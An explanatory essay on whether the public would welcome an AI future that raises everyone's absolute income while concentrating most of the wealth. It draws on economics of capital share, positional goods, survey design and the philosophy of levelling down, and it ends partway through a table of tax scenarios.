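# Inequality and absolute welfare in public attitudes to AI futures

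## The question: richer in absolute terms, further behind in relative terms

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make almost everyone richer while most of the gain goes to the few people who own the technology. Whether the public would welcome that future depends partly on whether people compare their lives with their own past or with other people's lives. If AI doubled your income, after inflation, and multiplied the average income in your country by eight, would you be better off, and would you vote for that future?

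Someone can say that she would be better off in this future and still vote against it without contradicting herself. The vote is about a whole society, not only her own life, so she may be thinking of poorer people, or of what richer people could do with their money. She may also be holding out for an option that isn't on the ballot, such as the same technology with a tax attached.

### Standards for comparing two futures

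Three invented people make the disagreement easier to see. Ben is the person in the opening choice.

| Yearly income | Without the AI boom | With the AI boom |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Ben | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Chloe | $60,000 | $840,000 |
| Average | $40,000 | $320,000 |

*Absolute welfare* means how well off a person is, regardless of what others have. If income is a fair guide to it, the boom makes all three people better off. That would make it a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off in absolute terms.

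*Relative position* means how a person's income, wealth or status compares with that of others. Ben's has worsened by some measures but not by others. He used to earn the average and now earns a quarter of it, but he is still second of three. His relative position also depends on his *reference group*, the people with whom he compares himself. He still earns double what Ana does, but he has gone from earning two-thirds of Chloe's income to less than a tenth of it. If Ben would turn down the extra $40,000 to avoid falling so far behind Chloe, he has a *positional concern*, meaning he cares enough about his relative position to give up some absolute welfare for it. He might also have a practical worry about *positional goods*, whose value to their owner depends on how much of them others have. One example is the best seat in the theatre, for which Chloe can now easily outbid him.

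*Inequality aversion* is a dislike of gaps between people, whether one has more or less than others, so Chloe can have it too. Judged on this ground alone, the boom is a change for the worse, because the top income goes from three times the bottom one to 21 times. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything, rises from 0.22 to 0.56.

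People who give *priority to the worst off* value a gain more the poorer its recipient is, but they don't object to the gap itself. They approve of the boom, since Ana gains and nobody loses. If a fire then destroyed half of Chloe's new income and helped no one, they would see nothing good in the narrower gap, though an inequality-averse observer would. But they would favour moving $20,000 from Chloe to Ana, even though the total would stay the same.

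### Why AI might produce concentrated abundance

The table's right-hand column is a small example of *concentrated abundance*, a future in which AI greatly raises total output and most of the gain goes to a small group. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives a much-discussed argument for expecting this future. It starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars or redistribution interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past and probably right about the future.

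An economy's income is divided between workers, who receive wages, and owners of capital, which is everything productive besides labour, who receive the rest. In rich countries, the owners' share has historically stayed between 20 and 40 percent, partly because capital needed workers to operate it. A third hammer adds little when a person has two hands, so accumulating hammers lowers the return on each one and makes workers more valuable. However much the rich saved, part of the benefit went to workers as higher wages.

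Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms shift between capital and labour when the relative price of the two changes. Accumulating capital shrinks capital's share of income if the elasticity is below one and enlarges it if the elasticity is above one. The economist Brian Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that most estimates are well below one.

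If machines can also do manual work, an extra robot no longer needs a worker to operate it. Robots then stay useful as they multiply, and the share of income going to their owners climbs towards 100 percent. Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches the same result with a formal model in *We Won't be Missed*. In the model, wages converge to the cost of the computing power that could reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of national output goes to zero.

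Trammell and Patel allow that absolute wages may be very high in their scenario, even though labour's share of output vanishes. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models a less extreme economy, in which labour's share falls whenever the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI capital exceeds one. Wages fall only if the elasticity exceeds a higher threshold, which is outside the range of existing estimates. Between the two thresholds, workers earn more every year but receive a smaller share of output, because output grows faster than pay.

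Who owns the capital then matters a great deal. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and they report that about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative net wealth. Stock ownership is even more concentrated. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded stock, and the poorer half own 1 percent. Much of poorer households' wealth is in modest homes, which contribute little to the production of chips or robots.

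What happens next depends on rates of return. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument from the blog No Set Gauge. In this argument, AI takes over all work, including founding companies, so nobody can rise by working. Everyone gets roughly equally good AI investment advice, so everyone earns the same return. If each person also reinvests the same fraction, wealth after *t* years is the starting amount multiplied by (1 + r)^t, where *r* is the yearly growth of reinvested wealth. The multiplier is the same for everyone, so each person's share of total wealth stays constant.

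If one person starts with $10,000, another starts with $10 million, and both fortunes grow by 50 percent a year, after ten years they will hold about $577,000 and $577 million. The poorer person will be about 58 times as rich as before but will still have a thousandth of the other's wealth. The popular phrase *permanent underclass* refers to people who could never move up in society once AI had made human labour worthless, but as this example shows, they could still be well off.

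Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini would settle at perhaps 0.95 even if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and suffered no shocks. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect the gap to keep widening rather than settle, since the rich tend to save more and can buy into private companies that small investors cannot. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today. These projections assume no strong redistribution. Trammell and Patel propose a steep, internationally coordinated tax on capital, and Alexander thinks governments would quite likely step in.

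Recent US figures match this scenario only loosely. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) that labour's share of income that quarter was the lowest since the series began in 1947. But Gregory Daco, chief economist of EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, that the productivity gains behind the record largely predate the AI boom. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in remarks reported by Reuters in *Fed's Barr* (2026) that competition could turn AI into a cheap commodity with widely shared gains, or a handful of companies could keep most of the gains.

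### The objection that people will still want people

The main economic objection is that some goods lose their value when a machine makes them. Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, groups these goods into a "relational sector" that includes teaching, therapy, hospitality and crafts. As AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people have more to spend and shift their spending towards relational goods. In an experiment that Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, participants bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44 percent and of AI-generated work by 21 percent. Imas concedes that labour's share of income may shrink but denies that it will shrink to nothing.

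Trammell took the objection seriously enough to build a model of it in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Let *K* be the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of goods that only humans can supply, and let a person's satisfaction be

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

In this example, machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people at most one, so the preference for human work is mild. Prices follow the value of one more unit. For machine goods that value is 10e^(−K), where *K* is their quantity. Once machine goods are plentiful, it falls by more than half each time *K* doubles, so total spending on them falls. If the quantity of human work, *L*, stays at 1, labour's share of spending is 9 percent when *K* is 1, 52 percent when *K* is 5 and 99 percent when *K* is 10. Almost all spending could therefore go to human work, such as concerts,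 in a world with abundant machine goods.

Trammell concludes that the taste for human work will slow the fall in labour's share but not reverse it. His formula treats machine goods as a single product that people tire of, whereas firms keep inventing new products. Original Coca-Cola had over half of US soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, because rivals developed other drinks. People's time is also limited, so they can't spend an evening at a human concert and also spend it on whatever machines can offer by then.

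Albrecht disputes the end point by looking at investment. People build machines only while the return covers wear, obsolescence and their preference for consuming now. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent on top, each new machine has to return 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, and capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 percent.

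These are good objections to the idea that labour's share of income would fall to zero. They are weaker objections to concentrated abundance, because an economy that paid three-quarters of its income to owners would still be extremely unequal if ownership stayed as narrow as it is now. The opening choice is therefore worth studying, though it isn't a forecast. The larger uncertainty may lie outside economics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, points out that the scenario depends on humans surviving, staying in control of AI and keeping their property.

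### Longtermism and existential risk

For some people, those assumptions are the main issue. *Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-run future, which could hold very many people, is a key moral priority. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Together, these ideas make a simple case for work on AI safety, because if AI could end humanity, even a small reduction in that probability protects an enormous number of possible lives. A rich but unequal future would not usually count as an existential catastrophe, unless its owners' rule permanently wasted most of humanity's potential. In his essay on wealth after AI, Alexander lists human extinction first among the reasons the forecast of frozen inequality might fail, and says he is "constantly surprised" by how few people consider it the deeper problem. People may put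 less value on saving a future in which they expect to be left behind, or they may find extinction harder to believe in than growing inequality.

### What surveys can show about such a future

Evidence on these attitudes comes mostly from surveys, which differ in what they measure. An ordinary poll records what people expect or favour. *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, cites an older poll in which about half of Americans thought that more use of AI would lead to greater income inequality and a more polarised society. This prediction does not show how much those people would mind that outcome or what they would give up to prevent it.

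A *two-worlds question* has respondents choose between a world where they have less but outrank others and one where they have more but rank lower. In Ben's version, the choice might be between earning $80,000 while others earn $60,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $400,000. Anyone who picks the first world gives up $20,000, at least on paper, but the choice alone doesn't show why. Respondents may care about rank itself, or they may suspect that houses cost more where everyone else is rich, even if the question states that prices are the same.

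In a *choice experiment*, people choose between options whose features the researcher varies at random to estimate how much weight people give each one. One pair of AI futures might differ in the respondent's own income, the average income and the tax on AI companies. Suppose people are equally drawn to a future that doubles both their own income and the average, and to one that triples their own income but multiplies the average by eight. Then the wider gap in the second future offsets its 50 percent higher personal income. The method can separate motives that a two-worlds question combines, but only if the researcher varies the relevant features, and weights estimated from modest gaps may not hold for very large ones.

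None of these methods lets people experience living in such a world. People may misjudge how they would feel after ten years of it, and a hypothetical choice has no consequences for them. A respondent who is told that AI will double her income may also vote against the AI future because she doubts she would get the money, whatever she thinks of the gap. Unless researchers also ask whether she believes the premise, they can't distinguish her distrust from Ben's positional concern.

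## The view that relative position matters even in abundance

People who think relative position matters even in abundance usually hold some mixture of two claims, one about scarce goods and one about comparison. If the AI boom makes Chloe richer than Ben, he could object that she can now outbid him for things that won't become more plentiful when machines do most of the work, such as a house by the sea. He could also object simply because he feels poorer next to her.

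### Goods that growth cannot multiply

The claim about scarce goods comes from the British economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). In the chapter "The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity", he argued that growth can never satisfy everyone's desire for distinction, exclusive access or a leadership post. He contrasted a "material economy", whose output rises as workers become more productive, with a "positional economy" of things that stay scarce or get worse as more people use them.

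Hirsch never gave a short definition of a positional good. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, uses his examples to reconstruct one, defining it as a scarce good whose supply can grow little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. This differs slightly from the usual meaning, because a stretch of beach qualifies even if its owner never compares it with anyone else's. Tyssedal suggests the term "fixed-supply goods", which avoids confusing the two meanings.

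Some limits on supply are physical, such as the fixed number of Old Master paintings. Others are social, because a status symbol stops conferring status when everybody has it, and a little-known resort loses its charm when enough people visit.

As incomes rise, more people pursue these goods, and the result depends on who controls access. If anyone can get in, the good becomes crowded, as when families move to a suburb to be near the countryside and the next suburb cuts them off from it. If owners can sell, the price rises until only the richest can afford it. For leadership jobs, employers demand higher qualifications, so applicants spend more years in education competing for the same posts. *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), the Harvard Crimson's review of the book, compares the process to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everyone does. Tyssedal stresses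 that this waste can arise even if nobody cares about status.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each represent a third of the people in a large country, where everyone rents land and spends the same fraction of income on it. Ben's group earns twice as much after the boom, but its share of the country's income falls from a third to a twelfth. Its share of the land falls equally, leaving it with a quarter of the land it had before. The share of Chloe's group rises from a half to seven-eighths.

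The opening question assumed that his income doubled after inflation, and a price index that included land would already count the higher rents. So having less land doesn't necessarily make him worse off overall. But his doubled real income could buy far more machine-made goods and far less land than before, and he may not like the exchange.

### Spending races

The American economist Robert Frank puts more weight on comparison. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he reports that most people would choose a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 square feet over a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would choose four weeks of holiday where others have six over two weeks where others have one. Comparison therefore seems to matter more for houses than for free time.

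This difference causes the race. Each family has a reason to give up free time for a bigger house, but when they all do, nobody's house stands out and everyone has less time off. Frank compares them to rival countries that keep buying weapons, end up no safer and have less left for everything else. If people compared holidays as keenly as houses, falling behind in free time would offset the appeal of a bigger house, and there would be no race.

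Frank also describes how spending at the top can affect people who never meet the rich. When top earners build larger houses, the people just below them come to expect larger houses and build them too, and so on down the income scale. The median new American house grew by about a third between 1980 and 2001, from under 1,600 square feet to over 2,100, while the median earner's income had grown by only about 15 percent since 1979. These figures fit his account but don't establish it, since cheaper credit could also have led people to build larger houses, and the typical buyer of a new house may not be the typical earner.

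Like Hirsch, he doesn't think the problem is mainly envy. A family that spends less than its neighbours on housing may have to send its children to a below-average school, which affects the children's prospects whether or not the parents envy their neighbours.

### A model of Ben's choice

A simple formula shows how strong a positional concern would have to be to turn Ben's gain into a loss:

satisfaction = own income − *g* × average income of others

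Here *g* is the strength of positional concern. At *g* = 0, Ben cares only about his own income, and at *g* = 1, he cares only about the difference between his income and the average. In *Levels and Subjects*, Mageli (2021) uses a linear model of this kind to design survey questions. She finds the value of *g* at which a person would be indifferent between two options by dividing the difference in the person's own income by the difference in other people's.

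Ben's income rises by $40,000 and the average by $280,000, so he is worse off whenever *g* is above 40/280, or one seventh. The starting income doesn't affect this threshold. If your income goes from 50 to 100 while the average goes from 50 to 400, the threshold is 50/350, also one seventh. The table gives each person's change in satisfaction, in thousands of dollars, for three values of *g*.

| | *g* = 0 | *g* = 1/10 | *g* = 1/3 |
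|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +20 | −8 | −73 |
| Ben | +40 | +12 | −53 |
| Chloe | +780 | +752 | +687 |

At *g* = 1/3, the break-even value in Mageli's questions, Ben would need about $133,000 after the boom to be as satisfied as he was before it. Ana is the first to lose as *g* rises, because she gains the fewest dollars. Average satisfaction still rises for any *g* below 1 because Chloe gains so much, but at *g* = 1/3, two of the three people would vote against the boom.

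Whether the boom leaves Ben worse off also depends on whom he compares himself with. These results assume that he compares himself with the whole country. If he looks only at neighbours who also went from $40,000 to $80,000, his satisfaction changes by 40 − 40*g*, which is a gain for any *g* below 1. If he gives a weight of *w* to the national average and the rest to his neighbours, the boom leaves him worse off only when *g* is above 1/(1 + 6*w*). At *g* = 1/3, this happens only if the national average gets more than a third of the weight.

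The form of the comparison matters too. Economists also use models based on ratios. If Ben's satisfaction is his income divided by the *g*th power of the average, the threshold rises from one seventh to one third, because his own income has doubled once while the average has doubled three times. If he cares only about rank, he loses nothing, because he is still second of three.

Elon Musk became the first trillionaire in the summer of 2026, and his fortune has since fallen from a peak of $1.4 trillion to $850 billion. Omary (2026), in *Why Humans Care More About Rank Than Riches*, notes that hardly anyone commented on the fall. In the linear model, it should please everyone who compares themselves with the average. The silence fits a concern for rank better, because $850 billion still puts Musk far above almost everyone, though public comment is a poor measure of satisfaction.

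### What AI would leave scarce

Land would stay scarce even if AI could do every job. So would human attention, because a day has only so many hours. Status is scarce because one person can't move up a ranking without someone else moving down. Influence has a similar limit. The philosopher Christopher Freiman points out in *Priority and Position* (2014) that doubling everyone's votes creates no extra political power. One person's greater influence could also threaten others in ways besides lowering their relative standing.

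Live events are a less clear case. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) cites the concert company Live Nation, which drew a record 159 million fans in 2025, as a sign that spending moves to what machines can't reproduce. But record attendance also means that the supply of concerts can grow, so front-row seats are closer to Hirsch's idea than concerts in general.

People may also create scarcity where technology has removed it. Alfano and Maffettone (2025), in *A world without work?*, imagine a machine that gives everyone any product for free. Designer trainers would no longer signal status, so people who wanted it would turn to things made with human time, and that demand would keep some people in work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) likewise predicts a "status games economy" in which proof of human involvement becomes a luxury. Research by Imas and Madarasz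 gives some experimental support for the underlying motive. People were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others couldn't have it.

Whether AI would raise the price of fixed-supply goods is less clear. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy in which automation makes one good cheaper while the supply of another, such as land, stays fixed. The price of land rises only if total spending on the automated good falls. For example, if the automated good's price falls to a tenth and people buy twice as much of it, they have more money left to bid for land, but if they buy twenty times as much, they have less left and land gets cheaper.

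In Song's model, the share of land a person uses also depends on ownership, because it is a weighted average of her shares of purchasing power and land ownership. If the two are weighted equally and Ben's group already owns a third of the land, the group ends up using about 21 percent, rather than the 8 percent it would get as renters.

Economic theory doesn't settle whether richer societies compete more for status either. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, finds no general reason to expect it. Ordinary goods become less valuable to people who already have plenty, but changes in prices can outweigh this. In a model by the economist Dennis Snower, however, technological progress lowers welfare once status goods make up a large enough share of output. Both results depend on what the models assume about people's wants. The journalist Timothy B. Lee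 (2016), in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, agrees with Hirsch that some goods have a limited supply but finds his conclusions needlessly gloomy.

### Comparison when goods are cheap

In *AI and the Human Condition*, published on Stratechery in January 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson uses his own experience of flying to illustrate how comparison can spoil material progress. His first flight, at about the age of ten, filled him with wonder and gave him some status in his small Wisconsin town, where many of his friends had never flown. Now he flies around the world and complains about the wifi. On Instagram, people can see strangers on private jets, so they compare themselves with a far larger and more glamorous group than he did as a boy. He concludes that people care more about how they compare with others than about how much they have.

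Part of this is just habit, and only the discontent about other people's jets depends on inequality. Flying would have lost its thrill for him even if nobody owned a private jet, and people in an equal society would get used to AI's products in the same way.

Thompson thinks Trammell and Patel find concentrated abundance alarming because people compare themselves with others, but he doesn't share their alarm. He doubts that it matters who owns the robots if AI can satisfy every material desire. He also thinks it is inconsistent to assume that jealousy will survive abundance while ignoring people's desire for one another, which he expects to create new work.

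In *Inequality in abundance*, a 2022 paper in a Frontiers journal, the legal scholar Stephanie Plamondon argues that cheap goods would not remove two harmful effects of inequality, mistrust and competition for status, because neither comes from a low standard of living. She notes that both problems remain in the United States even though televisions and mobile phones are now nearly universal there. She accepts that technologies such as 3D printing and robotics could make people's lives better, provided everyone gets access to them.

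Her most vivid evidence is an analysis of data from millions of flights by Katherine DeCelles and Michael Norton, which found that disturbances by passengers were almost four times as likely on planes with a first-class section. They were almost twice as likely when economy passengers had to walk past seated first-class passengers as when they boarded further back. Few passengers on either kind of flight were poor. The boarding result suggests that seeing the gap matters, as well as the gap itself, which is one reason to take Thompson's point about Instagram seriously. However, behaviour during a few hours in a cramped cabin may be a poor guide to how people would live with inequality when the rich are far away.

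Plamondon also describes experiments by Francesca Gino and Lamar Pierce in which participants paid themselves for a word task. When they took the cash from a table holding far more money than the task required, twice as many people overstated their results, and envy seemed to be a main motive. Plamondon warns against overinterpreting this finding because there had been no follow-up research. Her definition of inequality also includes actual or perceived injustice, so some of the harm she describes may come from a sense of unfairness rather than from having less than others.

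### Changing the comparison

People may be able to escape much of this by comparing themselves with someone else. Freiman makes this argument against philosophers who would reduce the wealth of the better-off to protect other people's self-respect. He argues that lawyers, athletes and artists seek recognition from different audiences, and that a philosopher loses no standing when a doctor publishes in a medical journal. He cites Robert Nozick's observation that people can give the most weight to whatever they do well, so everyone might feel near the top. Freiman adds that growth creates more of these contests, because film festivals, chess clubs and online games need money and free time. Ben's extra $40,000 could raise his standing in one of these contests even as he falls behind Chloe.

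Freiman also argues that people mostly compare themselves with those close to them. Partly narrowing the gap could then make matters worse, because Ben would start comparing himself with Chloe again. Thompson makes a similar point in a footnote, where he welcomes the idea of people leaving to explore the galaxy because they would be "out of sight, out of mind".

This is a strong reply to the claim that concentrated abundance must destroy people's self-respect. Frank agrees that local rank matters most, but his account of housing also shows how a distant fortune can affect Ben even if he never thinks about it, because each group copies the one just above it. And if social media feeds have made the distant rich seem close, local comparison offers less protection. Freiman answers this worry with a 2008 finding, which predates Instagram, that people's position in the national income distribution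 has little effect on their life satisfaction.

The reply is weaker for goods that people buy in the same market. Ben can be the best player in his chess club and still be outbid by Chloe for the house by the sea. Freiman answers that the supply of many goods looks fixed only at a given moment. Even the supply of apples is fixed today, but farmers can grow more, and a better-educated rival who takes one job may later create another. Freiman's answer holds for apples and has often held for jobs, but it fails for coastline and would fail for most jobs if AI made human labour worthless.

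In *Inequality and the competence gap*, the management adviser Luca Dellanna (2026) suggests that people may come to care less about status. He thinks they often want it as a shortcut to friendship and love, and that cheap AI coaching could help them find both directly. This seems plausible for friendship, since one friendship doesn't prevent another. It is less convincing when two people want the same partner, because both can get the same coaching.

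## The view that absolute welfare is what counts

In the linear model of comparison, Ana is the first person the AI boom leaves worse off, even though it doubles her income from $20,000 to $40,000. People who think absolute welfare is what counts believe the model is wrong about Ana, because her extra money buys the same food and medicine whatever Chloe earns. If AI also gives Ana 30 more years of good health, those years are worth just as much to her even if Chloe gets 60.

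On this view, voting down the boom just because Chloe gains too much would keep Ana poor. It might spare Ben some envy, but Ana, whom concern about inequality was supposed to help, would lose half her future income. Someone who holds this view can admit that envy hurts, as long as she thinks it hurts less than poverty or an early death.

### The moon argument

Scott Alexander makes a half-joking version of this case in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He wrote it for well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear that the next few years are their last chance to escape the permanent underclass. He expects AI to lead either to human extinction or to plenty for everyone, and he sees only a "tiny shoreline" of futures in between where a few oligarchs capture the wealth.

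Alexander tells these readers that they would be fine even on the shoreline. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give 10 percent of his wealth to the less fortunate. Alexander reasons that if Amodei ends up owning galaxies, the readers' worst case is a terraformed moon, one made fit for human life. He asks why anyone would spend the most eventful years in history trying to get a moon 20 percent bigger than everyone else's. He points out that churches are still named after St Veronica, who in Christian legend gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face, but nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year.

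The owner of such a moon would be far richer than anyone alive today but would have a negligible fraction of Amodei's wealth, so the example separates absolute welfare from relative position almost completely. It is a weak prediction, because one man's pledge is no guarantee and someone less generous might end up with the galaxies. Alexander later conceded that he got the tone wrong, and in *Open Thread 415* he explained the arithmetic behind the joke.

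### The arithmetic

If the economy grows a hundredfold and stock prices rise in proportion, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. Someone with no savings depends on redistribution, but the share of wealth that must be redistributed to support them falls as the economy grows. After hundredfold growth, all of today's output would equal 1 percent of the new total. The table adds the eightfold boom from the opening example to Alexander's two cases.

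| Growth of the economy | $25,000 in shares becomes | Today's output as a share of the new total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | $200,000 | 12.5% |
| 100 times (Industrial Revolution scale) | $2.5 million | 1% |
| 1,000,000 times (solar system colonisation) | $25 billion | 0.0001% |

Ana, Ben and Chloe earned $120,000 between them before the boom. After hundredfold growth they would earn $12 million, and a 1 percent tax would raise $120,000. If the government split this equally, each of them would get $40,000, as much as Ben earned before and twice as much as Ana did. Alexander points out that the United States already redistributes about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government.

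The part of the argument about savings covers fewer people than it might seem to. Trammell and Patel report that 42 percent of Americans held no shares in 2022. They also note that much of each year's growth comes from small new firms that take business from established ones while still privately owned, so a fund that holds only public companies could grow more slowly than the economy. Alexander replies that ordinary investors can buy shares in Google, or in companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that own parts of the AI start-ups. That helps people with money to invest, but everyone else would rely on redistribution.

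### The years before the growth

An economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes about 156 years to grow a hundredfold, and one that grows by 30 percent a year takes about 18. Alexander accepts that people in the first industries AI disrupts "may have a very bad time" in the meantime. He adds that this group could be very large, and that the bad period could outlast their savings.

Suppose Ben has $25,000 in shares when he loses his job. The shares return 30 percent a year, and he withdraws $10,000 at the start of each year to live on. By the start of the fourth year, the economy is only 2.2 times its original size and he has about $3,000 left, so he will never get his $2.5 million. If he had started with $50,000, his shares would have earned more each year than he withdrew, and he would never have run out. A modest difference in savings when the job disappears could therefore determine whether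 someone gets rich from the boom or runs out of money.

Redistribution is also harder at this stage. When the economy is 2.2 times its original size, replacing everyone's original income would still take about 46 percent of output. A government would only have to replace the income of people who had lost their work, but it would have to act long before the required share fell to 1 percent. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) estimates how capable AI must become before its profits could pay everyone a basic income, assuming that it replaces workers and no new jobs appear. The threshold depends partly on the public's share of AI revenue and on how competitive the AI market is. If AI can replace workers before it reaches that threshold, they will need another source of support.

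Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people with little saved when the transition begins could be unable to support themselves afterwards. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. Alexander expects the victims' suffering to end, so he doesn't call them a permanent underclass, but whether it ends depends on somebody giving them money.

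### Redistribution without bargaining power

By this arithmetic, a very rich society could afford to support everyone, but it might not do so. Alexander gives a reason for doubt in his earlier Astral Codex Ten essay on wealth after AI. Countries have needed educated, mobile workers to be rich and powerful, and those workers used their position to demand democracy and then a share of the wealth. If AI does the work, governments lose a major reason to look after their citizens, though existing democracies might continue for a while out of habit.

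On the other hand, automation would weaken a common argument against generous benefits, which is that they discourage work. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* notes that rich democracies already have taxes and safety nets but limit them partly for this reason. The concern makes little sense once the economy no longer needs people to work. Trammell and Patel also expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, and add that people see inequality from capital, especially inherited capital, as less just than inequality from wages.

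The rapid growth that makes the required share so small may also make the tax harder to collect, because investors can shift their capital to low-tax countries faster. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, it takes around a decade for her to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other. If it earns 100 percent, it takes less than a year.

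They think people who lost their jobs would still have some power, because even if they couldn't strike, they might be able to threaten destruction, for instance with engineered viruses. A reader objects in a comment beneath their essay that such weapons endanger people far more than a state that runs on machines. The objection seems right as far as it goes, and a threat of mass murder would be a poor basis for a welfare state in any case.

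The case is weakest for people in countries with little capital. Alexander's 25 percent figure is for redistribution within the United States. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, and Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or stop once machines can replace workers. People in poor countries would then need a share of wealth that foreigners own, and Trammell and Patel think redistribution between countries is even more utopian than a coordinated tax on capital.

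### Goods that absorb the gain

The arithmetic also assumes that a $40,000 income will buy what it buys now. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that even spectacular abundance will be finite, so who gets what will still depend on prices. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander himself expects anything in fixed supply, such as land on Earth or authentic art, to "balloon in value".

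Suppose Ben spends a fifth of his $40,000 on land, and its price rises a hundredfold along with the economy while other prices stay the same. The land that cost him $8,000 now costs $800,000. With the $32,000 he spends on everything else, he needs $832,000 a year to live exactly as before. The average income is by then $4 million, so he needs about 21 percent of the average, not 1 percent. In general, if *s* is the fraction of his budget that goes on such goods and the economy grows *G* times, the share he needs is

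*s* + (1 − *s*)/*G*.

This never falls below *s*, however large *G* becomes. Alexander's figure of 0.0001 percent therefore holds only if people spend almost nothing on goods in fixed supply, or if the prices of those goods rise much less than the economy grows.

The required share may be less than a fifth. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at about 5 percent, which would make the required share about 6 percent. They note that the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, because most of a house's price pays for the building or for being near other people. Ben could also accept less land in exchange for more of everything else. But Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to approach 100 percent eventually, if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, and even a remote plot could then be expensive.

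Shares of 6 or 21 percent are far above Alexander's range but below the 27 percent of income that he says the United States redistributes now. Scarce land makes his conclusion less dramatic but doesn't refute it. The bigger uncertainty is whether governments would keep redistributing on today's scale.

### The levelling-down objection

Suppose Ana and Ben are comfortable while Chloe owns a galaxy. Some people would still think the gap bad in itself. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a problem for this belief in *Equality or Priority?*. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be good in at least one way, however it happens. A disaster that destroyed Chloe's fortune and helped nobody would therefore be good in one way. Blinding everyone who could see would also be good in one way if half the people in the world were already blind. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection,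 and many people find it decisive.

The objection is that nothing about the disaster would be good, so an egalitarian can't answer it just by saying that the disaster would be bad overall. Most egalitarians already agree that it would be bad overall, because they care about welfare as well as equality.

Voting against the boom goes further than levelling down, because it makes Ana and Ben poorer as well as Chloe. But the levelling-down objection applies only to people who think the gap is bad in itself. People who dislike the gap because it causes conflict or gives some people power over others can reply that narrowing it does benefit somebody. Parfit also exempts people who object to inequality only when it results from wrongdoing, since they needn't welcome a disaster that happens to produce equality.

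In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the American philosopher Larry Temkin defends the belief that Parfit attacked. He traces the objection's appeal to an assumption he calls the Slogan, that one situation can't be worse than another if it is worse for nobody. He then looks for cases where people would reject it, such as a comparison of two afterlives in which the saints fare equally well. In the first, the worst murderers fare better than the saints, and in the second they fare worse than the saints. The first is worse for nobody, yet most people would find something bad about it.

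In another of his examples, a generation uses up natural resources and has children right away instead of saving resources and having children later. The later children would have had better lives, but they would have been different people, so the wasteful plan harms nobody. Most people still think it is worse. Temkin argues that if the Slogan fails in these cases, it can't rule out the idea that unfair inequality makes a situation worse in one respect. He writes, "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." He therefore accepts that a world where everyone is blind is better in one way than a world where only some are, but he doesn't want to blind anyone.

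Parfit (2012) replied that people should reject a theory that makes implausible claims about which facts can make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are sensible. Temkin's examples cast doubt on the Slogan, but they don't show that inequality is one of the exceptions to it. People may object to the murderers' comfort because of what the murderers did, but Chloe need not have done anything wrong.

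This disagreement makes little difference to the vote on the AI boom. An egalitarian like Temkin can regret the gap and still vote for a future that doubles Ana's income. An egalitarian would vote against it because of the gap alone only if she thought equality outweighed everyone's gains, including those of the poorest.

### The total, the worst off, or enough for everyone

People who care only about absolute welfare still disagree about whose welfare to improve. Suppose the boom has happened and the country is choosing a tax. The numbers below measure welfare rather than dollars, so each unit is an equal benefit to whoever receives it. In this example, 15 units are enough for a decent life.

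| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10 | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| Moderate tax | 16 | 20 | 50 | 86 |
| High tax | 22 | 22 | 34 | 78 |

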